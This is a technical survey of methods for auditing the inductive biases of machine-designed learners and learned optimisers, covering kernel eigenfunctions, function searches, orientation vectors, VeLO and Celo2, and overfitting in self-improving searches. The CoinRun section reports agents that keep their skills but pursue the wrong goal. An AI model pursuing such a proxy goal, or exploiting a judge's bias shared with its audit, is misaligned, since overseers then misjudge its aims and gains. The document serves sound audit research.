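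The transformer in the orbital experiment had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine these orbits from their state, which consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small data sets whose outputs were linear functions of the state and fine-tuned the transformer on them. Its extrapolations did not follow the state, and it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

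They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between each planet and its sun, and used an automatic search to find the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One depended on a single mass and did not include distance. When they gave another model the true state, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

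The probe evaluates the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure together, so a failure could come from either. It also doesn't show that transformers in general cannot acquire a Newtonian bias. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the problem to how the original model represented space and how much history it used. The transformers in that paper learned a geometric description of orbits, as Kepler did, when they used long histories, and a description based on forces when they used short ones. An audit of an update rule would have to keep the pretrained model and the small data sets the same and change only the rule used for fine-tuning.

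### Goals that earn the same reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent's rewards may be compatible with several goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) contains the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level. The agents could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills while pursuing the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

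Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with the coin's position varying only within the rightmost 20% of each level handled coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE reportedly generalised correctly after training with the coin always at the right. But ACE kept learning in the changed levels, without seeing rewards, so its success is not directly comparable with that of an agent that had stopped learning.

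An auditor could run the same test on DiscoRL's rule and PPO, using identical networks and training levels. The auditor should record whether each agent collects the coin, runs past it to the end, or does neither, because an agent that dies early reveals little about its goal. The coin should be off the direct route, since an agent heading for the end might otherwise collect it by accident. If agents trained with the two rules earn equal rewards in training but behave differently on these levels, the update rule affects which goal they learn. That result would be evidence about CoinRun, and extending the conclusion to more capable agents would need a further argument about which goals are simple to learn.

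### Rivals nobody has tested

An ambiguous-data test can only compare rules that somebody has thought of. In the invented example, the 41 networks that seemed to follow shape might have been counting corners or checking for a flat base. All three rules give the same answer for cubes and spheres, so adding more cubes and spheres would not help. A half-sphere lying on its flat side would separate the flat-base rule from the other two, but only an auditor who suspected that rule would include one.

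When Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on the board game Othello, the models did not behave as if they used the full board position. This result alone showed only that the models lacked the expected bias, so the researchers had to look for another rule the models might be using. They suspected that the models grouped together boards with the same legal moves, and further tests supported this. When asked to reconstruct the board, one model often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one.

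The auditor can look for signs of a missing rival. If a network's answers on conflict items vary in a consistent way that neither rule predicts, some third feature is probably involved. Changing one feature at a time can help the auditor find it, and automated searches for functions that a learner prefers can suggest candidates nobody had considered. Even if the right rival is on the list, the preference may change with network size, as it did in the question-formation experiments, or with feature strength, as it did with the bright pixel. The auditor should therefore repeat the test at several network sizes, feature strengths and learning rates, and limit the claim to the range in which the preference holds.

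## Finding and measuring the functions a learner prefers

An auditor can also study a learner's preferences without naming rival rules in advance. Some methods calculate or search for the functions that a learner generalises best. Others retrain the learner many times and count the functions it returns. Most of these methods work only on small problems.

### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is one of the few learners whose preferences an auditor can calculate almost completely. It predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar training inputs, using a formula called the kernel to measure similarity. A setting called the ridge lets its predictions on the training inputs differ slightly from their labels, and with zero ridge it fits the labels exactly.

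Each kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns whose weighted sums can form any function of the inputs. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue, and kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues.

Suppose there are only two inputs, A and B, which are equally common. One eigenfunction, "same", gives both inputs +1. The other, "opposite", gives A +1 and B −1. If their eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the similarity of each input to itself is 9 + 1 = 10, and the similarity of A to B is 9 − 1 = 8. After training only on A, with the label +1, the learner predicts 8/10 = +0.8 for B. This is close to B's correct label if the target is "same" (+1), but far from it if the target is "opposite" (−1).

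*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) measures this preference by learnability, which is the average, over all inputs, of the target's value multiplied by the learned function's value, with the target scaled so that its average square is 1. An eigenfunction has a learnability of 0 if the learner has learned none of it and 1 if the learner has learned all of it. Here "same" has a learnability of (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.8)/2 = 0.9, and "opposite" has (1 × 1 − 1 × 0.8)/2 = 0.1.

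For larger problems, Simon and colleagues derive an estimate. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ has a learnability of about λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the same for every eigenfunction. With zero ridge, κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to the number of training examples. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and a single example, this means

9/(9 + κ) + 1/(1 + κ) = 1,

which gives κ = 3 and learnabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The estimate has the right order and the right total, but the exact split was 0.9 and 0.1. The derivation isn't rigorous, because it replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian random numbers, and that is a poor description of a problem with two inputs. It matched experiments well on larger problems, including pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

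κ works like a moving threshold. The learner has mostly learned the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are far above κ and has hardly started on those far below it, and κ falls as examples accumulate.

A strong preference can also cause training to increase a learner's error. On "opposite", a learner that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1. After one example, kernel regression is right about A but predicts +0.8 for B instead of −1, so its error is 1.8²/2 = 1.62. Simon and colleagues show that the first few examples raise the error on any eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is small enough compared with the others.

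### The conservation of learnability

The learnabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1, which is n, the number of training examples. Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages zero over the inputs. Simon and colleagues prove that, with zero ridge, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to n. Unlike the estimate with κ, this law is exact even for a small training set. With a positive ridge, the learnabilities add up to less than n.

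The conservation law means that changing the kernel can only divide the same total learnability differently among functions. The no-free-lunch theorem is similar, but it averages over every possible target, while the conservation law requires far fewer functions. In one experiment, Simon and colleagues used ten points on a circle as the inputs, so ten orthogonal functions were enough. They used each function in turn as the target, and the learnabilities added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

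We can also use the law to prove that a task is hard. One such task is predicting the parity of d signs (their product), where each sign is +1 or −1 and d is odd. For a kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, parity has the lowest learnability of a group of 2^(d−1) orthogonal functions. Their learnabilities sum to at most n, so parity's is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 signs, reducing the mean squared error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. Yet parity has a very short description, so reporting only that such a kernel "prefers simple functions" would be misleading.

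The theory applies to some neural networks because ordinary training becomes equivalent to kernel regression as the layers become very wide. Networks with 500 units per layer matched the predictions well, and in one experiment so did much narrower ones. An evolved optimiser may have no equivalent kernel, but an auditor can still measure its learnabilities by training it on the eigenfunctions of a known kernel. For kernel regression, a plot of learnability against the logarithm of the eigenvalue is always the same S-shaped curve. Simon and colleagues suggest that the curve could help identify an unknown method that resembles kernel regression. If an evolved optimiser's results for some functions lie far from the curve, its preferences for those functions differ from those of kernel regression.

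### Searching for functions that a learner finds easy

Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, developed a search for learners that nobody can analyse by algebra. The search that designs a learner keeps the tasks fixed and changes the learner. Theirs keeps the learner fixed and changes the task:

1. Draw a set of inputs and let a neural network, the outer network, give each one a label.
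2. Train a fresh copy of the learner on about 30 of the labelled inputs.
3. Measure the learner's error on the other inputs.
4. Change the outer network's weights slightly to reduce that error, and start again.

The outer network ends up producing labels that the learner can predict from a few examples. Many other functions would fit those examples equally well, so the learner's success shows that it prefers the outer network's function.

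Without a further condition, the outer network would give every input the same label, which is very easy to learn. Dorrell and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the labels depart from an even spread between −1 and 1. Other ways of forcing the labels to vary gave much the same functions.

A single function gives little information about a learner's preferences, so the researchers repeat the search with an added penalty that makes each new function orthogonal to the earlier ones. When they ran the search nine times without this penalty, they found nine variations on the easiest kind of function and none of the next kind.

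One test of the method used a form of kernel regression with inputs on a sphere. Theory predicts that this learner's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, wave-like patterns that are harder to learn at higher frequencies. A single search found a function with 99% of its size in the lowest-frequency non-constant harmonics. In a series of six orthogonal functions, the first three overlapped with those harmonics by 96%, and the next three overlapped with the second-lowest group by 91%. The search also found smooth functions of rising frequency for an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, though no exact answer exists for comparison in that case.

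For kernel regression, the complete set of orthogonal functions describes the whole bias, because the average error on any target is a weighted sum of the errors on the eigenfunctions. Most neural networks don't have this property. A network may easily learn each of two functions and still fail to learn their sum, so the set is only a guide to the network's bias.

The outer network can also label data for two learners at once. It is then trained to minimise the first learner's error minus the second's, which favours functions that only the first can generalise. Dorrell and colleagues found a labelling on which kernel regression had about a tenth of linear regression's error. They warn that the search becomes unreliable when the two learners are fairly similar.

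They also used the method to examine design choices in a model of the fruit fly's smell circuit. In the fly, the inputs form groups, and a neuron connected to one member of a group is likely to connect to others. An earlier study found that networks with such groups generalised across each group on hand-made tasks. In the new searches, networks with groups showed this bias only when their connections also had to be positive.

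### Applying the search to a machine-designed learner

To use this method, an auditor must be able to retrain the learner on any labels and must choose a distribution of inputs. The search also tests the architecture, initialisation and training length, so these should match the learner's intended use. The result may also depend on the number of training examples, since a function that is easy to learn from 30 examples may not be the one the learner favours with 3,000.

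The basic method follows gradients back through the whole training run. This doesn't work for Lion, because the training labels affect the weights only through the signs of the updates. A tiny change in a label almost never changes a sign, so the gradient through training is zero almost everywhere. Dorrell and colleagues had a similar problem with a spiking neural network, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, and used a smooth approximation. An auditor could do the same for Lion, but would then have to check the resulting functions with Lion itself.

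The researchers also tested an evolutionary version. It needs only the learner's errors, so it would work even if the learner were an evolved program or code written by a language model. On kernel regression it found functions of rising frequency, but it missed one of the three lowest-frequency harmonics.

Computing time may be a greater obstacle. The learner has to train from scratch for every change to the outer network. If a run takes ten minutes and the search needs 5,000 changes, a single machine will take about 35 days. Evolution would take longer, because it tries several labellings before each change. The method is also limited to supervised learning, so examining DiscoRL would require a new way of generating environments.

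An auditor can isolate the effect of an evolved update rule by comparing two copies of the same network, one trained with the evolved rule and one with Adam. These copies may be too similar for the two-learner search. If so, the auditor could search for easy functions with each optimiser separately, then train the network with each optimiser on all the functions found. A function that the network learns well with only one of the optimisers is direct evidence of a difference between them.

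Interpreting the functions is harder when the inputs are images. Dorrell and colleagues ran the search on handwritten 0s and 1s with a small convolutional network as the learner, and 99% of the labels assigned by the resulting function matched the digits. They could recognise this function because people already have a name for it. With an unfamiliar function on photographs, the auditor might know only that the learner learns it easily.

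### Counting the functions that repeated training produces

A more direct method is to train the learner many times on the same data and record its predictions on the same unseen inputs each time. Each pattern of predictions is a function on those inputs, and its frequency shows how strongly the learner prefers it.

The small linear model of the coloured blocks can illustrate this, with the blue sphere and the red cube as the unseen inputs. Suppose the two starting weights are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The frequencies below follow from the algebra of gradient descent:

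| Step sizes | Colour rule | Shape rule | Both stable | Both unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour three times shape | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros occur because the model always gives the two unseen blocks opposite outputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the second learner follows colour in 99.9% of runs.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2020). For each function that fits the training data, they estimated how often networks trained by SGD arrived at it and how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fit the data. The two frequencies were closely correlated, and random weights strongly favoured functions with low complexity and low error. They concluded that a network's preference for some functions over others comes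 mainly from how its weights map to functions, and less from the optimiser.

An auditor can use the frequencies for random weights as a baseline. They don't depend on the update rule, so if a function appears much more often after training, the increase is evidence of what the rule adds. The correlation was measured for SGD and its variants, and an evolved rule may depart further from the baseline.

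*Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, examines how strong a simplicity bias has to be. There are far more complex functions than simple ones. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but makes each one only 30% less likely, the total probability of complex functions still grows by 40% per bit. If each becomes 60% less likely, the total shrinks by 20%. The researchers varied the bias by changing the spread of the networks' random weights. For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they combined the random networks' bias with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and this accurately predicted what SGD would learn. They concluded that networks succeed because real data are structured and the networks' simplicity bias is strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity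 increases.

Counting how often a learner produces each function becomes impractical as the number of unseen inputs grows. With two possible labels, five inputs can be labelled in 32 ways, but 100 inputs can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways, so every run may produce a different labelling. The auditor then has to group functions by some measure, such as complexity, and the choice of measure affects the result.

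### Inductive orientation vectors

George Montañez and his collaborators use such frequencies to compare learners. A learner's inductive orientation vector lists the probability that it produces each possible labelling of some held-out items, averaged over many training sets. The blocks example has only one training set, so the two vectors are the rows of the table: (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.736, 0.264, 0, 0).

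In *Vectorization of Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Bekerman, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimated these vectors for standard learners on ten data sets. They held out five items from each data set, which gives 32 possible labellings. They drew 800 random subsets of the remaining training data and trained each learner 20 times on every subset, or 16,000 times in all.

One of the learners was k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new item the most common label among the k training items closest to it. On a bank marketing data set, the probability of one particular labelling rose from 0.24 to 0.73 as k increased from 1 to 51. A larger k therefore made the learner much less sensitive to which examples it had seen. This change doesn't show what rule the learner was following.

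Bekerman and colleagues compare two learners by adding up the squared differences between their vectors. For the two block learners, this distance is 0.236² + 0.236², or about 0.11. After rescaling and averaging over the ten data sets, they found that a random forest of 100 decision trees was close to gradient boosting (0.038), another tree-based method, and far from naive Bayes (0.463), which treats the features as independent. An auditor could use the same distance to compare an evolved learner with familiar ones.

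The distance does not depend on how similar two labellings are. If one learner always answers 01110 and another always answers 01111, their distance is 2, the same as if the second always answered 10001. Five items are also a small sample of a learner's behaviour, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with different held-out items.

Bashir, Montañez and colleagues (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting*, define three further quantities that an auditor can calculate from these probabilities:

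- **Algorithmic bias** is the learner's probability of giving an acceptable labelling minus the probability of doing so by guessing at random.
- **Entropic expressivity** is the entropy of the vector, which measures in bits how widely the learner spreads its predictions.
- **Capacity** is the part of that spread that comes from changes in the training data and not from randomness in training.

If shape is the right rule for the blocks, the learner with equal steps has an algorithmic bias of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The learner with larger colour steps has an algorithmic bias of 0.014, even though it clearly prefers colour. Algorithmic bias therefore measures how well a learner's preference suits one target, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the learner has no inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. Both learners have zero capacity here because the training data never change. Their expressivities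 are 1 bit and 0.83 bits, which come entirely from the random starting weights.

*The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (2019) proves that no algorithm can have both high algorithmic bias and high expressivity. A learner that reliably succeeds on one target has to concentrate its probability on a few labellings, so it can't also spread that probability widely.

*Model Characterization with Inductive Orientation Vectors* (Pang-Naylor, Chen and Montañez, 2025) calculated all three quantities for well-understood learners. Adding trees to a random forest raised its algorithmic bias and lowered its expressivity. For single decision trees, the gap between expressivity and capacity was almost perfectly correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy. This makes sense because a tree that depends heavily on chance during training is probably fitting noise. The researchers say the method's weak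 point is the amount of computation it needs, and they leave larger models to future work.

Bashir and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every learner and data set, whether the learner will overfit. They construct a learner that runs an arbitrary program and memorises its training data only if that program stops, and no general procedure can predict whether a program will stop. An auditor rarely faces this problem. AutoML-Zero's programs, for example, contain no loops and run for a fixed number of steps, so the auditor can run them.

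### Inductive bias in bits

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measures how much inductive bias a task requires. For a chosen distribution of hypotheses, the measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random hypothesis reaches a given test error. If one hypothesis in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits. An earlier version of the measure, in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), considered only the hypotheses that fit the training data and counted those that generalise well.

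The number of bits a task requires depends heavily on the chosen distribution. If shape is the right rule for the blocks, the task requires 2 bits when all four labellings of the unseen blocks are equally likely. It requires 1 bit when the hypotheses come from the linear model with equal steps, and 1.9 bits when that model has larger colour steps.

For real data, Boopathy and colleagues compared hypotheses from a broad kernel method with trained neural networks that had nine layers:

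| Task | Bits, kernel hypotheses | Bits, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST digits | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, recognising characters from one example each | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

They conclude that simply choosing a neural network supplies a large amount of inductive bias for the first three tasks. It helps less with Omniglot because a learner has to use the relation between the new character and the examples, and a plain network has no built-in way to do this.

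Nobody could obtain these figures by counting, because 37.6 bits means that about one network in 200 billion is good enough, and 2,568 bits corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷³. Boopathy and colleagues instead trained a sample of hypotheses, fitted a curve to their test errors, and used it to estimate how rare much lower errors would be. The curve matched the errors they observed, but the largest figures depend on its shape far beyond the observed range.

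The same method can assign bits to an existing model by measuring how rare a test error as low as the model's is among the hypotheses. On photographs of house numbers, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored 67.5 bits, and the later DenseNet scored 507.1. Several simple models scored 0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because random networks in the sample did at least as well.

For a given task and set of hypotheses, the score depends only on the model's test error, so it would miss most of the disagreement that Cortesi and colleagues found between share-price forecasts. It measures how much useful bias a learner has, but not which functions the learner prefers.

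For an evolved optimiser, an auditor could use a simpler version of this method, with networks trained by Adam as the hypotheses. If one in 64 Adam runs reached the evolved optimiser's typical test error, the evolved optimiser's advantage on that task would be 6 bits. A few thousand runs would be enough to estimate that fraction by counting, without fitting a curve.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access required | Main cost | Suitable problems | Result |
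|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel eigenfunctions | The kernel and the distribution of inputs | Matrix calculations, with no training | Kernel methods and very wide networks | A ranking of functions |
| Search with an outer network | Ability to retrain on new labels, and gradients for the fastest version | Thousands of training runs, one after another | Fast learners and inputs that people can plot | Examples of easy functions |
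| Repeated sampling and orientation vectors | Ability to retrain | Up to thousands of runs, which can take place in parallel | A few unseen items with a few possible labels | Frequencies of functions |
| Bits | Test errors of many sampled models | Training the sample | Image data sets of moderate size | One number for each task and error level |

All but the first of these methods work on a learner whose code is secret, provided that the auditor can run it. For an evolved optimiser that trains small networks in seconds, repeated sampling is a good place to start because it makes no assumptions about gradients or the shape of a curve. If the optimiser's frequencies differ from Adam's, the auditor can use an outer network to search for functions that explain the difference. Any function found this way can then serve as one of the rivals in a conflict test on larger networks.

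### The lack of precise descriptors

Current methods cannot precisely describe how the biases of two similar modern networks differ. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* that such differences matter in practice. They trained more than 6,000 small language models after changing the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal signals. An automated procedure fitted two new curves, with 64 numbers each, to one data set. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new models with them.

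Curves fitted to a data set improved results on that data set in all seven cases. Curves fitted to Wikipedia text also helped with other English text, but those fitted to mathematics questions made models worse at language. Curves fitted to scrambled text worked very badly, so the successful ones must reflect the structure of the data and not just word frequencies.

Part of the effect was present before training. The new curves raised accuracy on mathematics questions from 22.3% to 39.5% when the researchers froze a four-layer model's random weights and trained only the layers that convert words to numbers and back. Changing 128 numbers had evidently altered which functions the model could easily learn.

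Even so, Teney and colleagues can't say in general terms what the new curves prefer. They point out that there is no precise description even of the difference between GeLU and ReLU, two standard activation functions. Yet in their experiments GeLU did better on language and code, and ReLU did better on mathematics. Most measures of complexity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish architectures. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so the differences may shrink in larger ones.

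An auditor who compares two similar learners therefore has to illustrate the difference with specific functions. The auditor can list functions that one learner learns from 30 examples and the other does not, with each learner's error, so that other people can test the claim.

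## How far audit results extend to new tasks

An audit may list the functions that one learner picks up from 30 examples and another does not. This list describes both learners on the tasks the auditor has tried. What the auditor can say about a new task depends on where that task comes from. Sampling theory can support claims about tasks from the same source as the tested ones, such as another pair of classes from the same photograph collection. Experiments can support claims about a wider family that the auditor can describe, such as language models up to ten times larger. For tasks of a kind that nobody has specified, people have mostly relied on general arguments about what learners prefer.

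### The task environment

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter gave the standard definition of "the same source". His task environment is a probability distribution over tasks, with a distribution of examples for each task. The outer loop draws search tasks independently from the first distribution, draws examples independently within each task, and chooses a bias. Baxter proved that, with enough tasks and enough examples per task, average performance on the search tasks will be close to average performance on new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks and examples needed depends on how rich a set of biases the search can choose from.

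Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, work in the same setting. In one of their examples, the learner fits a linear model but pays a penalty for moving its weights away from a fixed vector. The outer loop chooses that vector from earlier tasks, so the vector is the learned inductive bias. They bound the difference between a learner's average loss on the search tasks and on new ones. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and the search scores each trained model on examples held back within the task, the expected difference is at most

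√(I / 2N),

where N is the number of search tasks and I is the mutual information between the search data and the chosen learner. Mutual information measures how much the choice of learner reveals about the data. A search that picks from a fixed list of 10,000 learners can reveal at most ln 10,000, or 9.2, in the units of this formula. The bound is then 0.21 for 100 tasks and 0.02 for 10,000.

Evolutionary searches have no fixed list of programs, so the auditor has to count every program the search could have returned, which may be far more than it tried. For a learned optimiser with 197 weights, each stored in 32 bits, I could be as high as 4,370. An auditor relying on that figure alone would need about 218,000 search tasks to guarantee a difference below 0.1. The true value of I is probably much lower, but it is hard to calculate. If the search scores models on their own training examples,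 the bound has a second term, which shrinks as each task supplies more examples.

### Fourteen tasks without a failure

An auditor can avoid most of this difficulty by freezing the learner and testing it on fresh tasks. Suppose the auditor defines failure in advance, for example as a higher final loss than Adam's, then draws 14 tasks independently and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁴, which is 5% when p is about 19%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 19%.

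| Independent tasks | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 14 | 1 | 30% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

With no failures and a fair number of tasks, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks.

The calculation requires that the auditor draw the test tasks independently from the same distribution as the user's tasks, and that none of them influenced the choice of learner. Repeating a task with new random seeds measures the learner's performance on that task more precisely but does not add a task.

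Benchmark tasks rarely meet these conditions. People choose them because the data are public, the tasks run quickly, or earlier methods have published scores. Goldie and colleagues complain that suites for testing algorithm-discovery agents often contain similar problems, such as small data-science competitions. Tasks may also share data or come in families, as VAD-CFR's 14 test games did. If 14 tasks fall into five families whose members all succeed or fail together, there are only five independent results, and the limit rises from 19% to 45%.

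An auditor can draw independent tasks from a task generator such as DiscoGen, so the calculation applies without changes. The claim covers only that generator's distribution, and the user still has to judge whether their own task could plausibly have come from it.

### Extending a result along named axes

The claim "This optimiser beats Adam on language models of up to ten billion parameters" covers a family of tasks that nobody has sampled at random. To support it, the auditor names the variables on which the family differs from the tested tasks, tests several values of each, and gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. For an optimiser, the obvious variables are training length and model size, but batch size, architecture and the kind of data can also change the result.

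The largest attempt to build a general-purpose learned optimiser relied on a wide range of search tasks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) trained an optimiser in which one network takes in data about each layer of a model and generates a smaller network to update that layer's parameters. The search covered thousands of tasks and took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). The researchers reported that VeLO needed no tuning, and that on more than 14% of their test tasks it was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size.

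A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four tasks from a standard benchmark for optimisers: classifying photographs, predicting properties of molecules, predicting clicks on advertisements, and reconstructing medical scans. VeLO has no step size to set, but the user has to tell it how many steps training will last, and this input needed tuning. VeLO reached the target training loss in time on the advertising task only when the researchers entered 75% of the full number of steps, and on the molecular task only when they entered the full number.

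Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO was not consistently better or faster than the hand-designed optimisers, even though they left those at their default settings. On photographs, VeLO's final training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047), yet its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimisers. One explanation they offer is that VeLO's original test suite resembled its search tasks more closely than this benchmark did. The results on these four tasks refute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often it fails.

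### Learned optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Newer learned optimisers use much less computing and leave more of the design to people. Celo (2025) needed 24 GPU-hours of search and beat tuned hand-designed optimisers on a variety of tasks, but it did not work on large ones. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this failure to the step-size schedule, which Celo learned along with its update rule. Their new version, Celo2, learns only the update rule and leaves the step size to the user. Its search took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

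| Axis | Search tasks | Most distant test | Result for Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Tiny image classifiers | Language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger | Better than tuned AdamW and VeLO |
| Training length | 100 to 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps on an image transformer | Better than tuned AdamW and VeLO |
| Kind of task | Image classification | Reinforcement learning on Atari games | About level with tuned AdamW |

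Celo2's design gives some reason to expect results like these. It rescales every update to a standard size, so an unfamiliar task cannot cause enormous steps by making the network's raw output large. VeLO has no such rescaling, and Moudgil and colleagues report that it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. However, people designed the rescaling, and Celo2 also uses Muon's treatment of weight matrices and AdamW for some other parameters. In most of the tests, the researchers tried seven step sizes and reported the best result. Claims about Celo2 therefore have to cover the learned network, the hand-designed parts and the tuning together.

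The original search never scored runs longer than 2,000 steps. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit with a search method called ELO. ELO saves the model at the point of lowest loss in a run and often starts the next run from there, so the search spends more time on the late stages where learned optimisers tend to fail. To keep the search stable, the optimiser imitates a hand-designed one at first, then gradually stops imitating it. With an older, simpler learned optimiser, ELO raised an image transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.1% to 75.2%.

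ELO also improved Celo2, but its advantage over Muon disappeared in the largest language model:

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | ELO-Celo2 against AdamW | ELO-Celo2 against Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 20 | Better | Better |
| 124 million | 20 | Better | Better |
| 1.3 billion | About 8 | Better | Worse |

Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have given the wrong result for the third. The cause is uncertain because the largest model also had less than half as much training text per parameter. Training the 124-million-parameter model on eight tokens per parameter would show whether shorter training alone favours Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

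They also found that image models trained with learned optimisers needed more heavily altered training pictures than those trained with AdamW, and overfitted without them. With the amount of alteration that suited each optimiser, the image transformer scored 76.4% with ELO-Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. A comparison under AdamW's usual settings would have misrepresented this difference. A user who switches to ELO-Celo2 but keeps AdamW's training recipe is therefore not working under the conditions in which ELO-Celo2 scored higher.

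### Reusing held-out tasks

Huang and colleagues chose how often ELO should resume from a saved run by narrowing the options to three values on the search tasks, then picking the one that gave the lowest validation loss on the 124-million-parameter language model. They also used the 30-million-parameter model to compare which hand-designed optimiser ELO should imitate, so neither model is strictly a held-out task. ELO-Celo2 lost to Muon on the third language model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The paper describes no such choice for that model, apart from the tuning that every optimiser received.

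*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how much improvement a search can report when nothing has improved. Suppose a search scores a starting learner and 99 changed versions, all equally good, and accepts a version whenever it beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third 1 in 3, and so on, so the search accepts 4.2 changes on average. If the errors also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average reported gain is 2.5 points, although the average gain on fresh tasks would be zero.

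Choosing among a few candidates on held-out tasks has a smaller effect of the same kind. If three settings are equally good, the best of their three scores will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The problem may be milder in practice, because scores on the same tasks tend to rise and fall together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. An auditor should still count the choices that each held-out task has influenced and keep some tasks for a single final test.

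Many researchers don't keep separate tasks for testing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. The share was only 45% in a random sample checked by a person, who made fewer mistakes than the language model that did much of the classifying. Just 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete reruns of the search, so most could not show whether their success was repeatable.

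### Errors that the search and the audit share

Testing on new tasks will not expose a flaw in how the search measured success if the audit uses the same measure. For example, Sygkounas and colleagues used a score that did not reflect any collapse in performance after an agent's peak, so an audit that used the same score on new environments would miss such collapses too.

Proposition 2 in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's paper states how large such an error can be. The judge that scores candidates during the search has some systematic bias, b, which may differ from one candidate to another. The audit's grader shares a proportion λ of it. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, λ is 0, and if the auditor uses the same judge in the same way, λ is 1. The proposition assumes that the rest of the audit's error averages zero for every system the search could select. Then:

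expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × (expected rise in b from the first system to the last).

If λ is not negative, every accepted change raises b by at least δ > 0, and no change lowers b, then the audit overstates the gain by at least λ × δ × the expected number of accepted changes.

Suppose the search accepts ten changes, each of which adds 0.02 to the judge's bias, and λ is 0.5. The judge's bias rises by 0.20, and half of that increase carries over to the audit, so the audit overstates the gain by 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.10. If the true gain is 0.05, the measured gain, ignoring noise, will be 0.25 in the search and 0.15 in the audit. Testing on a thousand more tasks with the same grader would reduce the noise in the audit's estimate but would not remove the 0.10 error.

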